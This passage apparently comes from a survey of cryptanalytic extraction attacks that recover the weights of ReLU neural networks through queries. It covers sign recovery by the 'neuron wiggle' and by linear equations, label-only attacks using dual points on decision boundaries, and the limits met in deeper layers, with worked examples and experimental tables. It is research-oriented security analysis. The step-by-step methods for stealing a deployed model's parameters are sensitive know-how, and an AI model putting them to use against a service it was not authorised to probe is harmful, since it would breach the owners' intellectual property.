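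Wide layers help the attacker because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so a push along one neuron's weights hardly moves any other single neuron. For a layer of n neurons with random weights, Canales-Martínez and colleagues estimate that the push changes all the other neurons combined about as much as it changes the target. If the attacker controls only d directions, the signal falls to about √(d/n) of its full strength. With 68 directions and 256 neurons, it would be about half as strong, which a vote can still detect.

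They warn that the wiggle may not suit narrow layers. Liu and colleagues later confirmed this on a network with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each, where the wiggle found all eight signs in only two of the seven layers after the first.

### The last hidden layer

In the last hidden layer, new regions don't make the vote more reliable, because each neuron reaches the output through the same fixed weight everywhere. If that weight is small, almost every critical point can give the wrong sign for the neuron. Canales-Martínez and colleagues instead use the fixed weights to set up linear equations for the signs.

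The method first measures each neuron's outgoing weight by taking a forward and a backward step from a critical point and adding the two output changes, which cancels the other neurons' contributions. At (4, 0) in the original example network, the output changes were 0.4 and 0 while û moved by 0.2, so û's outgoing weight is (0.4 + 0)/0.2 = 2. The same measurement for v̂ gives −3. Neither result depends on the unknown signs.

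Now let s1 be 1 if û has the right sign and 0 if it has the wrong one, and define s2 in the same way for v̂. With the right sign u passes on max(0, û), and with the wrong one max(0, −û). Both cases fit the formula max(0, −û) + s1·û. The output is therefore

2·(max(0, −û) + s1·û) − 3·(max(0, −v̂) + s2·v̂) + b.

At (0, 2), (2, 2) and (10, 2), where the outputs are 7, 11 and 1, this gives

- 4·s1 − 12·s2 + b = 7
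- 8·s1 − 18·s2 + b = 11
- −4·s1 + 2·s2 + b = −1

and the solution is s1 = 1, s2 = 0 and b = 3. The attacker keeps û's sign and flips v̂'s. A layer of d neurons needs at least d + 1 inputs. They must give independent equations, but they don't have to put each neuron on both sides, because s1 is multiplied by û on either side.

### A network with 1.2 million weights

Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested the three methods on their image classifier, which has about 1.2 million weights. It was trained on CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and classified 52% of the test images correctly, which is typical for a fully connected network. Solving the systems of equations recovered every sign in layers 1, 2 and 8, taking about 16 seconds each for layers 1 and 2 and about three minutes for layer 8.

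The researchers tried the wiggle on all eight layers, with 200 critical points per neuron, and it got 10 of the 2,048 signs wrong. Seven of these were in layers 1, 2 and 8, where the attacker can use the other methods. The remaining three were in layer 7 and had close votes, such as 105 for the wrong sign and 95 for the right one. The researchers expected more critical points to correct all ten.

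The paper's headline figure, 32 minutes on a 256-core computer, is a projection. The wiggle took an average of 234 seconds per neuron, so processing all 256 neurons of a layer in parallel would take about four minutes per layer. Processing every neuron in the network one at a time would take five and a half days.

They also tested a network with 100 inputs and three hidden layers of 200 neurons each, where every neuron had random weights and was active about half the time. The wiggle recovered every sign in the first two layers, although they were twice as wide as the input. Finding critical points took about 110 seconds per neuron in the trained classifier, compared with 10 in random networks of the same size, partly because training had left some neurons always or almost always inactive.

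In all of these experiments, the attacker already had the correct signatures of every layer. The paper therefore showed that recovering the signs was no longer the obstacle, but it did not demonstrate extraction of a whole network.

### Running both steps together

Foerster, Mullins and colleagues combined the signature recovery of 2020 and the wiggle in one program for a paper at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. They tested it on networks trained on random data, on MNIST and on CIFAR10. They argued that earlier comparisons had been unfair because they mixed different kinds of training data, network sizes and random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices).

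Much of the wiggle's apparent slowness came from software. The original program sent its queries through a slow TensorFlow function, which Foerster and colleagues replaced with direct matrix multiplication. The table gives times for the second hidden layer of networks trained on random data.

| Network | Signatures | Signs, exhaustive | Signs, wiggle, original program | Signs, wiggle, shared program | Signs, wiggle, 15 points |
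|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-5-5-1 | 18 s | 76 s | 157 s | 0.8 s | 0.05 s |
| 40-20-20-1 | 28 s | 194 s | 318 s | 3.5 s | 0.3 s |
| 60-30-30-1 | 42 s | about 62 days | 479 s | 6.5 s | 0.5 s |
| 100-50-50-1 | 207 s | not given | 845 s | 20 s | 1.8 s |

The last column shows the effect of their own improvement, using 15 critical points per neuron instead of 200. This made sign recovery up to 16 times faster. It sped up recovery of the whole layer by a factor of at most 2.5, and usually only 1.0 to 1.2, because recovering the signatures now took most of the time.

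A complete extraction of an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons took 98 minutes, compared with 150 before. These times leave out the step that refines the weights, and they assume that every earlier layer is already correct. (The paper gives this network 16,721 parameters, but its layer sizes give 54,465.)

### Neurons that more points do not settle

They could reduce the number of points to 15 because more points hardly helped. The confidence level settled after about ten points, and for many networks the number of correct signs stopped rising by 25, contrary to the expectation that more critical points would correct the remaining errors. Liu and colleagues later ran the wiggle on a network with the same layer sizes as the CIFAR10 classifier and still got 15 signs wrong, using up to a million critical points in total.

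According to Foerster and colleagues, a neuron's sign is hard to determine when its weights are close to those of other neurons in its layer, because pushing the input along its direction then moves the others almost as much. They tested this by changing the weights of two hard neurons. The wiggle found the right sign when the weights were moved away from those of neighbouring neurons and the wrong sign when they were moved closer, both times with high confidence. Voting across points averages out errors that vary between them, but it could not correct this one because most points shared it.

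*Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) reports similar trouble with PReLU, a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative values instead of replacing them with zero. The wiggle performed worse on PReLU networks than on ReLU networks, even when the number of critical points per neuron was raised to 2,000 for one network and 4,000 for another.

Even a few wrong signs greatly reduce the copy's agreement with the original. In a CIFAR10 network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, agreement fell to about 95% with one wrong sign in the second layer, to between 55% and 68% with five, and to 27% with 28 wrong signs. An attacker who made these errors couldn't finish the copy, because signature recovery would fail in the next layer.

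Foerster and colleagues proposed using that failure. The attacker sets aside the neurons whose signs are low-confidence and starts recovering the next layer once for every combination of those signs. Five such neurons require 32 parallel runs. A wrong combination produces wrong signatures, which lead the attacker to points that aren't critical. The output changes at the same rate on both sides of such a point. After 10 to 20 of these failures, or about 100 queries, the attacker can drop the run.

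This brings back the exponential search, but only for the hard neurons. The researchers expected at most ten of these per layer, which would require up to 1,024 runs, and didn't implement the parallel version. In 4 of 13 trained networks, the low-confidence group also left out one neuron with a wrong sign. Liu and colleagues later combined the system of equations with the wiggle to avoid the search.

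### Stuck at the fourth hidden layer

Signatures became much harder to recover with depth. In an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, recovering the third layer's signatures took about 19 hours and 44 million queries, while finding its signs took half a second. In a network with eight such layers, Foerster and colleagues stopped after 36 hours, when they had recovered 6 of the 16 signatures in the fourth layer and none in the eighth. Errors from earlier layers can't explain this, because the program started each layer with the correct weights for all the layers before it.

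Much of the difficulty again comes from a lack of diverse inputs. After training on real data, many neurons seldom switch on, so few critical points reveal their outgoing weights. For a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, recovering the second layer's signatures took about 34 times as long after training on MNIST as after training on random data.

Foerster and colleagues therefore changed the targeted search for missing weights. Their version tracks the missing entries and directs the search towards points that would reveal them. It discards points that only repeat a known partial signature and stops storing points for neurons whose signatures are complete. They also fixed a bug that sometimes made the search loop forever. For one MNIST layer of 64 neurons, discarding points halved the time but reduced the queries by only a sixth.

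They had less success speeding up the refinement of weights. Their changes cut its time from 35 to 23 seconds per neuron in a small MNIST layer, but it remained the slowest step. They recommended skipping it or running it while recovering the next layer. Without refinement, the weights were accurate to between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁰, which was enough to find the signs and start on the next layer, but the researchers worried that the errors would build up in deeper networks.

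The results also depended heavily on the random seed. For the second layer of the MNIST network with three hidden layers, three of four runs took more than 1,000 seconds each and got 4, 5 and 10 of the 16 neurons wrong. The fourth run took 54 seconds and got all of them right. Foerster and colleagues wrote on their conference poster that the practical limit was around four hidden layers with fewer than 256 neurons each, although in their test the fourth layer was unfinished after 36 hours.

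## Recovery when only the predicted label is returned, 2024 to 2026

A service that returns only the predicted class hides the slopes that attackers compare on the two sides of a kink. The service in the earlier example reports only whether the example network's output exceeds 10. Along the line y = 2, the raw output has five visible kinks, but the label changes only twice, at x = 1.5 and x = 5.6, and no neuron switches at either point.

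The attacker can still study the shape of the boundary between the classes. The output is affine on each linear region, so the points where it equals 10 form a straight line there, or a flat piece if the network has more than two inputs. The boundary can change direction only where a neuron switches. In the example, the "yes" points fill a six-sided figure.

| Corner | Neuron that switches there | Boundary from here to the next corner |
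|---|---|---|
| (1.33, 2.17) | neuron 3 | x + y = 3.5 |
| (2.75, 0.75) | neuron 2 | 6y − 2x = −1 |
| (4.57, 1.36) | neuron 3 | 2.5x − 4y = 6 |
| (8.09, 3.56) | v | 6x − y = 45 |
| (8.6, 6.6) | neuron 2 | 7y − 2x = 29 |
| (1.33, 4.52) | v | x = 1.33, back to the first corner |

Neuron 1 and u create no corners in the boundary because both are active everywhere on it. The output can reach 10 only if u is at least 7, and u is negative whenever neuron 1 is inactive.

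Labels also determine less about the output layer than raw outputs do. Biswas and colleagues point out that the labels stay the same if we multiply every class score by the same positive number or add the same number to every score.

### Using the flat pieces

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack that aims to recover a functionally equivalent network from labels alone. It applies to networks with a single output, where the label shows only whether the output is positive. The attack finds points on the decision boundary by binary search between inputs with different labels, then measures the boundary's orientation at each point. This gives the direction of the network's gradient but not its magnitude.

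If only one first-layer neuron is active at a boundary point, the boundary there is perpendicular to that neuron's weight vector. For instance, only neuron 1 is active on the side x + y = 3.5, which is perpendicular to its weights (1, 1). For a neuron in a deeper layer, the attack needs a point where that neuron is the only active one in its layer and every neuron in the previous layer is active. A network with n hidden neurons requires n + 1 points with suitable activation patterns. The attacker can't see the patterns, so they try every way of choosing these points from their collection and discard the resulting copies of the network that don't fit.

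This takes a very large number of queries and a great deal of computation. Chen and colleagues estimate that the number of queries grows in proportion to 2^n, because rare patterns turn up only in a large collection, though the 2025 paper that improved on their attack describes it as polynomial. The computation grows as n·2^(n² + n + k) for k hidden layers, which is about eight million for four neurons in one layer and about 5 × 10^34 for ten neurons in two layers.

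Their experiments therefore use at most four hidden neurons, though networks with many inputs can still have many weights. The largest network had 25,120 inputs, four hidden neurons and 100,489 parameters, and recovering it took up to 107 million queries. For networks with 784 inputs and two hidden neurons, trained to tell two handwritten digits apart, 1.3 million queries were enough to recover every parameter to within 0.00013.

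The required patterns may also never occur. On the boundary in the example, neurons 2 and 3 are never active alone. Chen and colleagues left this limitation for future work.

### Walking along the boundary

At Eurocrypt 2025, Carlini and a mostly different team from the 2020 attack used the corners instead. They call an input a dual point if it lies on both a neuron's critical surface and the boundary between two classes.

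1. Take two inputs with different labels, such as (0, 2) and (2, 2), and search between them for the boundary. It is at (1.5, 2).
2. Step away in a random direction and search again for a nearby boundary point, say (1.6, 1.9).
3. Keep going in the direction from the first point to the second. The points (2, 1.5) and (2.5, 1) are still on the boundary, with different labels on either side. At (3, 0.5), every nearby label is "no", so the boundary has bent somewhere in between. A further search places the bend at (2.75, 0.75).
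4. Find the boundary again beyond the bend, for example at (3, 0.83), and measure which way it faces before and after.

To measure the direction in step 4, the attacker moves 0.3 in x and finds that the boundary has moved 0.1 in y, so the boundary is perpendicular to (−1, 3). For a small colour photograph with 3,072 inputs, each measurement takes 3,071 binary searches.

### Why one dual point is not enough

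Let a be the weights of a first-layer neuron. At one of its dual points, let n₋ be the slope of the difference between the two leading class scores on the neuron's inactive side, and n₊ the slope on its active side. As with raw outputs, the two differ by a multiple of the weights:

n₊ = n₋ + γ·a.

With only labels, however, the attacker knows the directions of n₋ and n₊ but not their lengths, and so can't compute their difference. The vector a could be any linear combination of the two, so one dual point narrows it only to the plane they span.

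Suppose the neuron has three inputs and weights (1, 2, 2), and that at one dual point the boundary has normal vector (1, 0, 0) on one side and (1, 1, 1) on the other. Their linear combinations are all the vectors whose second and third entries are equal, which include the true weights but also others, such as (5, 1, 1). At another of the neuron's dual points, the normal vectors are (0, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 2), and their linear combinations are all the vectors whose third entry is twice the first. Only multiples of (1, 2, 2) satisfy both conditions.

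Geometrically, the two flat pieces of boundary meet in a crease, which Carlini and colleagues call the dual space. It has two dimensions fewer than the input space, so with three inputs it is a line. The neuron's plane contains this line but could be at any angle around it, and a second line in the same plane fixes the angle. Biswas and colleagues prove that two dual spaces with different orientations are always enough for a first-layer neuron with at least three inputs. With two inputs, a dual space is a single point and has no orientation, so the attacker can use only the positions of the points. For instance, the attacker can draw neuron 2's line through (2.75, 0.75) and (8.6, 6.6), but has to know that these two corners come from the same neuron.

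The second dual point must come from a place where the boundary has a different direction, because another point along the same crease gives the same plane of candidates, however far away it is. The attacker needs a point where other neurons have switched and changed the boundary's direction, or where a different pair of classes meets. The new direction must also not be a combination of a and the old one.

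The same calculation shows which dual points come from the same neuron. Two dual spaces of the same first-layer neuron both lie in its hyperplane, so together they span one dimension fewer than the input space. Dual spaces of different neurons normally span the whole input space, provided it has at least four dimensions. Carlini and colleagues found that this test separated the two cases almost perfectly, and they removed the rare false matches by checking dual points in groups of three.

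### The condition for deeper layers

For a deeper neuron, the attacker first has to translate each dual space into changes in the previous layer's outputs. Take a small step s along the dual space, and let J be the matrix that converts a change in the input into a change in those outputs. The attacker can compute J from the layers already recovered. The neuron's pre-activation stays at zero along the dual space, so its weights a satisfy

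a · (J·s) = 0.

Each independent vector J·s removes one dimension from the set of possible weights. If the previous layer has m neurons, the attacker needs m − 1 independent vectors to narrow the weights to a single direction. The positions of the dual points provide further equations, which can make up for missing independent vectors and also give the bias.

If a neuron in the previous layer is inactive at every dual point found for the target neuron, its column in the matrix contains only zeros, which leaves the same gap as in a partial signature. The attacker has fewer points to fill this gap, because a critical point can now be used only if it also lies on a class boundary.

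Carlini and colleagues' attack on an image classifier used a few thousand dual points for the first layer but up to millions for later layers, because some neurons were almost always inactive.

### Signs from distances

The neuron wiggle compares how much the output changes on a neuron's two sides, which an attacker can't see from labels. Carlini and colleagues instead measure how far they can walk along the boundary in each direction before a neuron in a later layer switches and bends the boundary. On the active side, the target neuron's changing output adds to the changes in later layers, so their pre-activations tend to move faster and reach zero sooner. At each dual point, the attack therefore counts the shorter walk as a vote that its side is the active one. The attacker already knows where neurons in the same or earlier layers switch, so they can recognise the bends these cause and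 keep going.

In the example, v is the only later neuron that bends the boundary. Here are the votes for neurons 2 and 3, with distances measured along the boundary.

| Dual point | Neuron | Distance to v, active side | Distance to v, inactive side | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.33, 2.17) | 3 | 2.36 | 8.08 | right |
| (4.57, 1.36) | 3 | 4.15 | 6.28 | right |
| (8.6, 6.6) | 2 | 3.08 | 7.56 | right |
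| (2.75, 0.75) | 2 | 6.07 | 4.36 | wrong |

Neuron 3 gets the right sign, while the vote on neuron 2 is tied. A larger network has many more dual points, but the number needed depends on how lopsided the vote is. If 65% of a neuron's dual points give the correct sign, about 100 votes are enough for 99% confidence in the sign. If only 55% do, it takes about 1,000.

In the last hidden layer there are no later neurons, so the walk ends where the boundary meets another class's boundary instead.

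### Nearly a million parameters

Carlini and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR10 network with 3,072 inputs, three hidden layers of 256 neurons each, a fourth hidden layer of 64 neurons, and ten output classes. The network has 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters. Most of the extracted weights were correct to at least 18 binary digits. The distance vote found all 832 signs, though 13 neurons in the second and third layers needed a second run with new points because the first vote was too close. Recovering the signatures took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine with a GPU, and finding the signs took about eight and a half hours.

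An attacker with only labels could not have reproduced these runs as they stood. The researchers

- assumed that they had recovered all earlier layers perfectly before starting on each one;
- computed the boundary's direction from the network's own formula instead of measuring it with queries;
- left out the time for grouping dual points by neuron, which would have taken weeks with their simple method of comparing every pair;
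- supplied the sign test with points on the target neuron's surface and with the boundary's directions.

They described the program as a proof of concept and left a full attack using only labels to future work. The test is evidence that the individual steps work at a realistic size, but it can't show whether errors would build up from layer to layer, because the recovery of each layer started with exact weights for the layers before it.

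### Neurons that hardly ever switch

Carlini and colleagues say their attack needs time and queries polynomial in the size of the network. Ito, Miura and Todo dispute this in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025). The claim assumes that an attacker can find dual points for every neuron with a polynomial number of queries. This assumption is reasonable if all neurons switch about equally often, but Ito and colleagues argue that it fails in deep networks.

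They trained networks with 20 layers of 256 neurons on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and measured how often each neuron was active on random inputs. In each layer, they identified the neuron least often active and the one least often inactive. The probability that the first was active and the probability that the second was inactive both fell roughly exponentially with depth.

They then collected a million dual points and counted how many belonged to each neuron. The count was proportional to 2p(1 − p), the chance that two random inputs fall on different sides of the neuron's surface, where p is the probability that the neuron is active. A neuron that is inactive on one input in a billion would therefore account for about two in every billion dual points, up to a constant factor. If the neurons that switch least often between active and inactive keep switching less often at the same rate in deeper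 layers, the number of queries needed grows exponentially with depth.

The attacker can safely leave out a neuron that is always inactive, but one that is always active, which Ito and colleagues call persistent, affects the next layer. In the example, neuron 1 is active everywhere on the boundary. If the attacker leaves it out and calculates v's weights from v's two corners, with the bias scaled to −3, the weights from neurons 2 and 3 come out as about −0.36 and 0.64 instead of 4 and 5.

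In a larger network, the error from one missing neuron is smaller but doesn't go away. Ito and colleagues left out a single persistent neuron in the ninth layer and tried to recover the tenth. As the researchers added dual points, the estimated weights got closer to the true ones, then stopped improving. The error was smaller in wider networks, but that doesn't help an attacker who can't choose the target's width.

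Their measurements are strong evidence against a polynomial cost for this attack on deep networks, though they don't prove it. When a neuron never switched in the sample, they could conclude only that its probability of switching was below what they could measure. Their networks had 20 layers, while the Eurocrypt attack recovered nearly all the weights, at least with help, of a network with four hidden layers. The counts are also for searches that start from random inputs. A walk directed towards a chosen neuron, like the one from 2020, might reach a rare switch sooner, but not a switch that no input produces.

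### Reading an always-active neuron from the next layer

Ito and colleagues also propose a way around persistent neurons, which they call cross-layer extraction. A neuron that is always active passes on its pre-activation unchanged, so the attacker can treat it as if it had no ReLU. In the example, neuron 1 always contributes x + y + 1 near the boundary, and we can write v directly in terms of x, y and the other two neurons:

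v = 4h2 + 5h3 − 3x − 3y − 6.

This expression is zero at every critical point of v, so the attacker can solve for the coefficients without knowing anything about neuron 1. Four critical points where neuron 1 is active are enough, such as (3.5, −1.5), (7, −1), (9, 2.5) and (0, 31/7). The coefficients of x and y, (−3, −3), are a multiple of neuron 1's weights, (1, 1). The constant −6 combines neuron 1's bias with v's own, and the attacker can't separate them but doesn't need to. The copy gives the same label as the original for every input, even though neuron 1 no longer has a ReLU.

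The points must still be diverse for the remaining neurons. If neuron 2 were active at all four points, its output would be x − y − 2, and the attacker couldn't separate its contribution from the direct effect of x and y. Ito and colleagues therefore want every neuron that isn't persistent or always inactive to be active at some points and inactive at others, much as in the fully diverse sets of 2020.

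If a layer has several persistent neurons, the attacker can recover only a mixture of their weights from each next-layer neuron. Enough mixtures give the span of the weight vectors but not the individual vectors. The span is sufficient because, without ReLUs, any set of vectors with the same span works equally well. The researchers tested this on MNIST networks of three widths, whose fourth layers had 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons. They found the correct number of persistent neurons each time, and the recovered span differed from the true one by an angle of about 10⁻⁸.

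The copy can be wrong on an input that makes a supposedly persistent neuron inactive, or activates one that the attacker assumed was always inactive. If the attacker makes one of these assumptions about each of N neurons, and each assumption fails on at most a fraction ε of inputs, the copy is right on at least a fraction 1 − Nε of inputs. Ito and colleagues thus give up exact recovery to keep the number of queries realistic. They also stress that their attack and the one it corrects are theoretical, because both assume that the attacker can locate dual points without numerical error.

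### Right labels from wrong weights

Biswas and colleagues took the program from Eurocrypt 2025, adapted it to Leaky ReLU, and added a learning stage that turns partly recovered weights into a complete classifier. (Like PReLU, Leaky ReLU shrinks negative values, here to a hundredth of their size.) They list six points at which the program uses information that labels don't provide:

- the gap between class scores, to detect the boundary;
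- exact slopes, to refine boundary points;
- hidden neurons' outputs, to group dual points by neuron;
- the true weights of earlier layers, to attack deeper ones;
- the true weights of the target neuron, to fix its scale and check candidates;
- true weights and biases, to carry out the sign walk.

The experiments are called assisted extraction because the program could read the gap between class scores. In a network with four hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons, trained on artificial clusters of points, it recovered the weight directions of 142 of the 256 neurons with this help and 24 without it.

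On networks of this size, the program with all the help recovered 51 to 57 of the 64 neurons in the deepest hidden layer with Leaky ReLU and none with ReLU, across eight random seeds. Inactive neurons may explain the failure. Two neurons in the third layer of the ReLU network were inactive on every one of more than 200,000 test inputs. If they were also inactive at the dual points, their columns would be empty and the rank condition for the fourth layer would fail. With Leaky ReLU, an inactive neuron still passes on a small change, so its column isn't empty.

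The comparison is imperfect, however, because the ReLU version accepted a candidate if it passed a numerical version of the rank test, whereas the Leaky ReLU version accepted it if it was close enough to the true weights, which no attacker could check. In the smallest networks, with eight neurons per layer, the order was reversed, and the program recovered an average of 4.9 neurons in the deepest layer with ReLU and 3.3 with Leaky ReLU.

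The learning stage estimates biases from the dual points, fits an output layer to the target's labels, searches for better signs and then trains the weights that are still missing. On the artificial data, the finished copies almost always predicted the same labels as the target, even when much of the copied network was wrong. One copy of the 256-neuron ReLU network matched every test label with 139 recovered directions and about half of their signs correct. In a separate run on the same network, fitting the output layer raised agreement from 14% to 100% before the search for signs began. Student networks trained on labels alone also reached 100%. The clusters are easy to separate, so a fitted output layer can classify them using many different sets of hidden neurons.

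Biswas and colleagues also replaced the sign walk with one that did not read the target's weights. The share of correct signs fell from 69% to 46%, no better than guessing, but the finished copies still agreed with their targets on an average of 99.7% of test inputs. An attacker who checked only the labels would therefore have had no reason to think that many of the signs were wrong.

Some of these differences appear on inputs unlike the test data. The copy with 139 recovered directions agreed with its target on only 43% of inputs spread more widely over the input space.

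Recovering weight directions correctly does not guarantee that a copy's labels will match the target's. A copy of a CIFAR10 classifier with Leaky ReLU used the recovered directions of 97% of the neurons but matched only 58% of the classifier's labels. A student network trained without any of the recovered weights matched 53%.

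## Deep layers and the weights no tested input exposes, 2025 to 2026

By 2024, even attackers who saw raw outputs had not got past the third hidden layer of a deep trained network. Foerster and colleagues had given up on a fourth layer after 36 hours. Liu and colleagues found that computing time was not the only problem. The 2020 method for recovering signatures also makes two kinds of mistake that become more common with depth. The first version of their paper, posted in June 2025, covers signatures, and the version for the Eurocrypt conference in May 2026 describes a complete attack.

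They tested it on three networks with eight hidden layers each. Model I has 3,072 inputs and eight neurons per hidden layer, and learned to classify CIFAR10 photographs. Models II and III have 784 inputs and learned from MNIST digits. Model II has eight neurons per hidden layer, and Model III has 16.

### Too few directions to test

The first mistake can be seen in the example network at (8.4, 2), a critical point of u. All three first-layer neurons are active there, so three weights contribute to the jump in slope, (−2.5, 4). But the attacker can only move in x and y, which gives two equations:

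a1·(1, 1) + a2·(1, −1) + a3·(0.5, 2) = (−2.5, 4).

For every number t, (0.75 − 1.25t, −3.25 + 0.75t, t) is a solution. Setting t = −1 gives the true weights, (2, −4, −1). A program that returns the smallest solution would give (−0.6, −2.44, 1.08), which is not a multiple of the true weights, and the attacker would have no warning of the error.

Image classifiers have hundreds or thousands of inputs, so the shortage of independent equations usually comes from an earlier layer. If only two first-layer neurons are active at some input, small steps can change the values entering any later layer in at most two independent directions. An attacker working on the third layer might then have five unknown weights, one for each active second-layer neuron, but only two independent equations. One earlier layer with too few active neurons is enough to cause this. If each earlier layer had a 60% chance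 of having enough, independently of the others, two layers would both have enough 36% of the time, and six layers would all have enough less than 5% of the time. In Model II, only about 6% of the critical points in layer 4 gave a unique answer, and the share was lower in deeper layers.

Liu and colleagues keep the whole set of solutions and intersect it with the set from another critical point of the same neuron. At (4, 0), where neuron 3 is inactive, u's partial signature is (2, −4, ?), times an unknown factor λ. Both points must give the same weights for neurons 1 and 2, so

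- 0.75 − 1.25t = 2λ
- −3.25 + 0.75t = −4λ

The only solution is t = −1 and λ = 1, which gives the full set of weights, (2, −4, −1). The second point has to come from a different linear region. At (10, 3), for example, the same neurons are active as at (8.4, 2), so the attacker would get the same set of solutions.

Liu and colleagues would not accept even the match with (4, 0), because two equations in two unknowns nearly always have a solution. If the attacker mistakenly used (7, −1), a critical point of v with the partial signature (−3, 4, ?), the calculation would also give exactly one answer, about (3.82, −5.09, −2.45), which fits no neuron. They therefore require more equations than unknowns. Suppose two points share ℓ active neurons in the previous layer, and their solution sets have k and m free directions. The points may be merged only if

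ℓ > 1 + k + m.

The 1 stands for the unknown factor λ. The example network is too small to meet this condition at (8.4, 2), but wider layers often meet it. In Model II, the attack could use at least 90% of the critical points on the target layer. Intersecting three sets at a time would make even more points usable, but Liu and colleagues intersected only pairs because larger combinations would have slowed the attack considerably.

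### Deeper neurons that pass for neurons of the target layer

The 2020 method treated a group of matching signatures as proof of a neuron in the target layer. But a deeper neuron can also produce matching signatures. In the example network, u does so at points on the same stretch of its surface.

In general, false matches arise when two critical points of a deeper neuron have the same activation pattern in the target layer and every layer between it and that neuron. These layers multiply their input by the same matrix at both points, so the deeper neuron's signature looks like that of a single neuron in the target layer. The layers before the target may have different patterns at the two points, so each false partial signature can supply entries the other lacks, just as genuine ones do.

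Liu and colleagues first try to remove individual points that belong to deeper layers. For each point, they assume it belongs to the target layer, calculate 100 places where its surface should then cross surfaces they have already recovered, and query the network there. If the surface is missing from any of these places, it must have bent at a neuron they haven't recovered, so the point belongs to a deeper layer. The 2020 attack used a similar test while walking along a surface. Some deeper points still pass because their surfaces don't happen to bend before the places tested.

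After intersecting the solution sets, they discard a group of matching points if

- it has fewer than a tenth as many points as the largest group;
- its matches with points already identified as deeper number more than 10% of its size, or 20% in Model III;
- it has any such matches and at least half of its weights are still missing.

These rules can also reject a correct group. At (0, 0), only neuron 1 is active in the first layer, so the jump at this critical point of u gives (1, 1), which is neuron 1's signature. The correct group for neuron 1 would therefore match a deeper point. Liu and colleagues found two neurons with this problem in their experiments and describe a check for it.

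False groups are less of a problem in wide networks, where two points rarely share a pattern across several layers. In a network with 16 hidden layers of 256 neurons each, 100,000 critical points gave 189 groups of more than two points for layer 4. Only three were false, and none of those had more than four points.

Intersecting the sets takes the most computation in such a network, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of points and only about 12% of the points belonged to layer 4. The false weights measured at a deeper neuron's critical points are sums over many paths through the network, so they tend to vary more than genuine weights. The researchers could raise layer 4's share to as much as 26.5% by discarding points with unusually varied weights. They estimated that this would make the merging at least five times as fast, but reached the limits of their hardware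 before they could measure the speedup.

### Signs from neighbouring regions

Having too few directions also limits the method that solves for all of a layer's signs at once. At (1, 1) in the example, the method gave only one equation, c1 + c2 = 2, for the coefficients of the two second-layer neurons. Liu and colleagues get the missing information in two ways.

The attacker combines equations from neighbouring regions. The coefficients depend only on which neurons are active in the target layer and the layers after it. Between (1, 1) and (5, 1), neuron 2 switches on, but u stays active and v stays inactive, so c1 and c2 do not change. A small step in x at (5, 1) gives −c1 − (1/3)·c2 = −2. Combined with the equation from (1, 1), this gives c1 = 2 and c2 = 0, so v is inactive. To find such regions, the attacker looks for long stretches of a random line on which only neurons from earlier layers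 switch.

They also use the neuron wiggle, but only its clearest votes. If the vote on v is clear enough, the attacker can set c2 to zero at (1, 1), and the one equation available there gives c1 = 2. In a larger layer, the attacker removes inactive neurons from the equations in this way, starting with the clearest vote, until the equations can be solved. The solution then determines the signs that the wiggle left uncertain.

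Given exact earlier layers, the combined method found every sign in Model II and in a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, where the wiggle alone got 15 wrong. In one layer of this larger network, however, one version of the method relied on a vote with only 56% on the winning side, so the method might not find every sign in other networks.

### Weights that no critical point of the neuron can show

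Some weights remain unknown even when every measurement is correct. Liu and colleagues call a weight effective if at least one input in the tested domain activates both of the neurons it connects. An attacker can ignore the others, since they never affect the output on that domain. Effective weights that the attack misses are either query-intensive or unreachable. A query-intensive weight is observable at some of the receiving neuron's critical points, but the search has not found any of those points. An unreachable weight is not observable at any of the receiving neuron's critical points.

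To picture an unreachable weight, draw a square in which x and y both run from −10 to 10. Draw a vertical line at x = 2 for a neuron b, which is active to the right of the line and passes on x − 2 there. Draw another vertical line at x = 0 for a neuron t in the next layer, with the pre-activation x + 3b. (The x reaches t through a neuron that is active on the whole square.) Since t is active everywhere to the right of x = 0, the square has three vertical strips:

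| Strip | b | t |
|---|---|---|
| x below 0 | inactive | inactive |
| x from 0 to 2 | inactive | active |
| x above 2 | active | active |

All of t's critical points lie on the line x = 0, where b outputs zero. An attacker who measures there would get the same jump in slope if the weight from b to t were 0 or 1 instead of 3, and following the line up or down the square would not help. The weight still matters elsewhere, such as at x = 5, where t's pre-activation is 14 but would be 5 if the weight were zero.

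More queries or greater precision cannot solve this problem for any method that reads a neuron's weights only at that neuron's own critical points. The attacker's inputs must include a critical point of t at which b is active, and the square has none. Having b active on some inputs and inactive on others is not enough.

Liu and colleagues also leave out neurons that never switch between active and inactive on the tested domain. They argue that recovering the last layer accounts for any that are always active, although Ito and colleagues found errors when such a neuron is left out.

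### What more critical points achieved

The share of weights recovered can be misleading, because one missing weight may affect a large part of the domain and another almost none of it. Liu and colleagues measure coverage, the share of the domain where the output does not depend on any unrecovered weight. If only the weight from b to t were missing in the square, coverage would be 60%, because b and t are both active on the other 40%. Rounding errors do not affect coverage, so it separates missing information from imprecise measurement.

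The researchers attacked each layer separately, using the exact weights of all earlier layers. They used 500 critical points for the first layer and either 3,000 or 6,000 for each later one.

| Model | Critical points per later layer | Unreachable weights | Query-intensive weights | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 3,000 | 5 | 18 | 91.75% |
| II | 3,000 | 8 | 11 | 74.12% |
| II | 6,000 | 8 | 5 | 74.78% |
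| III | 3,000 | 0 | 25 | 71.35% |
| III | 6,000 | 0 | 7 | 79.53% |

Doubling the number of critical points more than halved the number of query-intensive weights in Model II, but all eight unreachable weights remained and coverage hardly changed. Model III had no unreachable weights, and its coverage rose by eight percentage points. Two networks are not much evidence, but one would expect this difference from the geometry.

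The table also shows that the number of missing weights is a poor measure of coverage. Model I was missing 23 effective weights but had much better coverage than the second run of Model II, which was missing only 13. Those 13 are about 0.2% of Model II's 6,728 weights, but they affected a quarter of the domain.

### Whole networks

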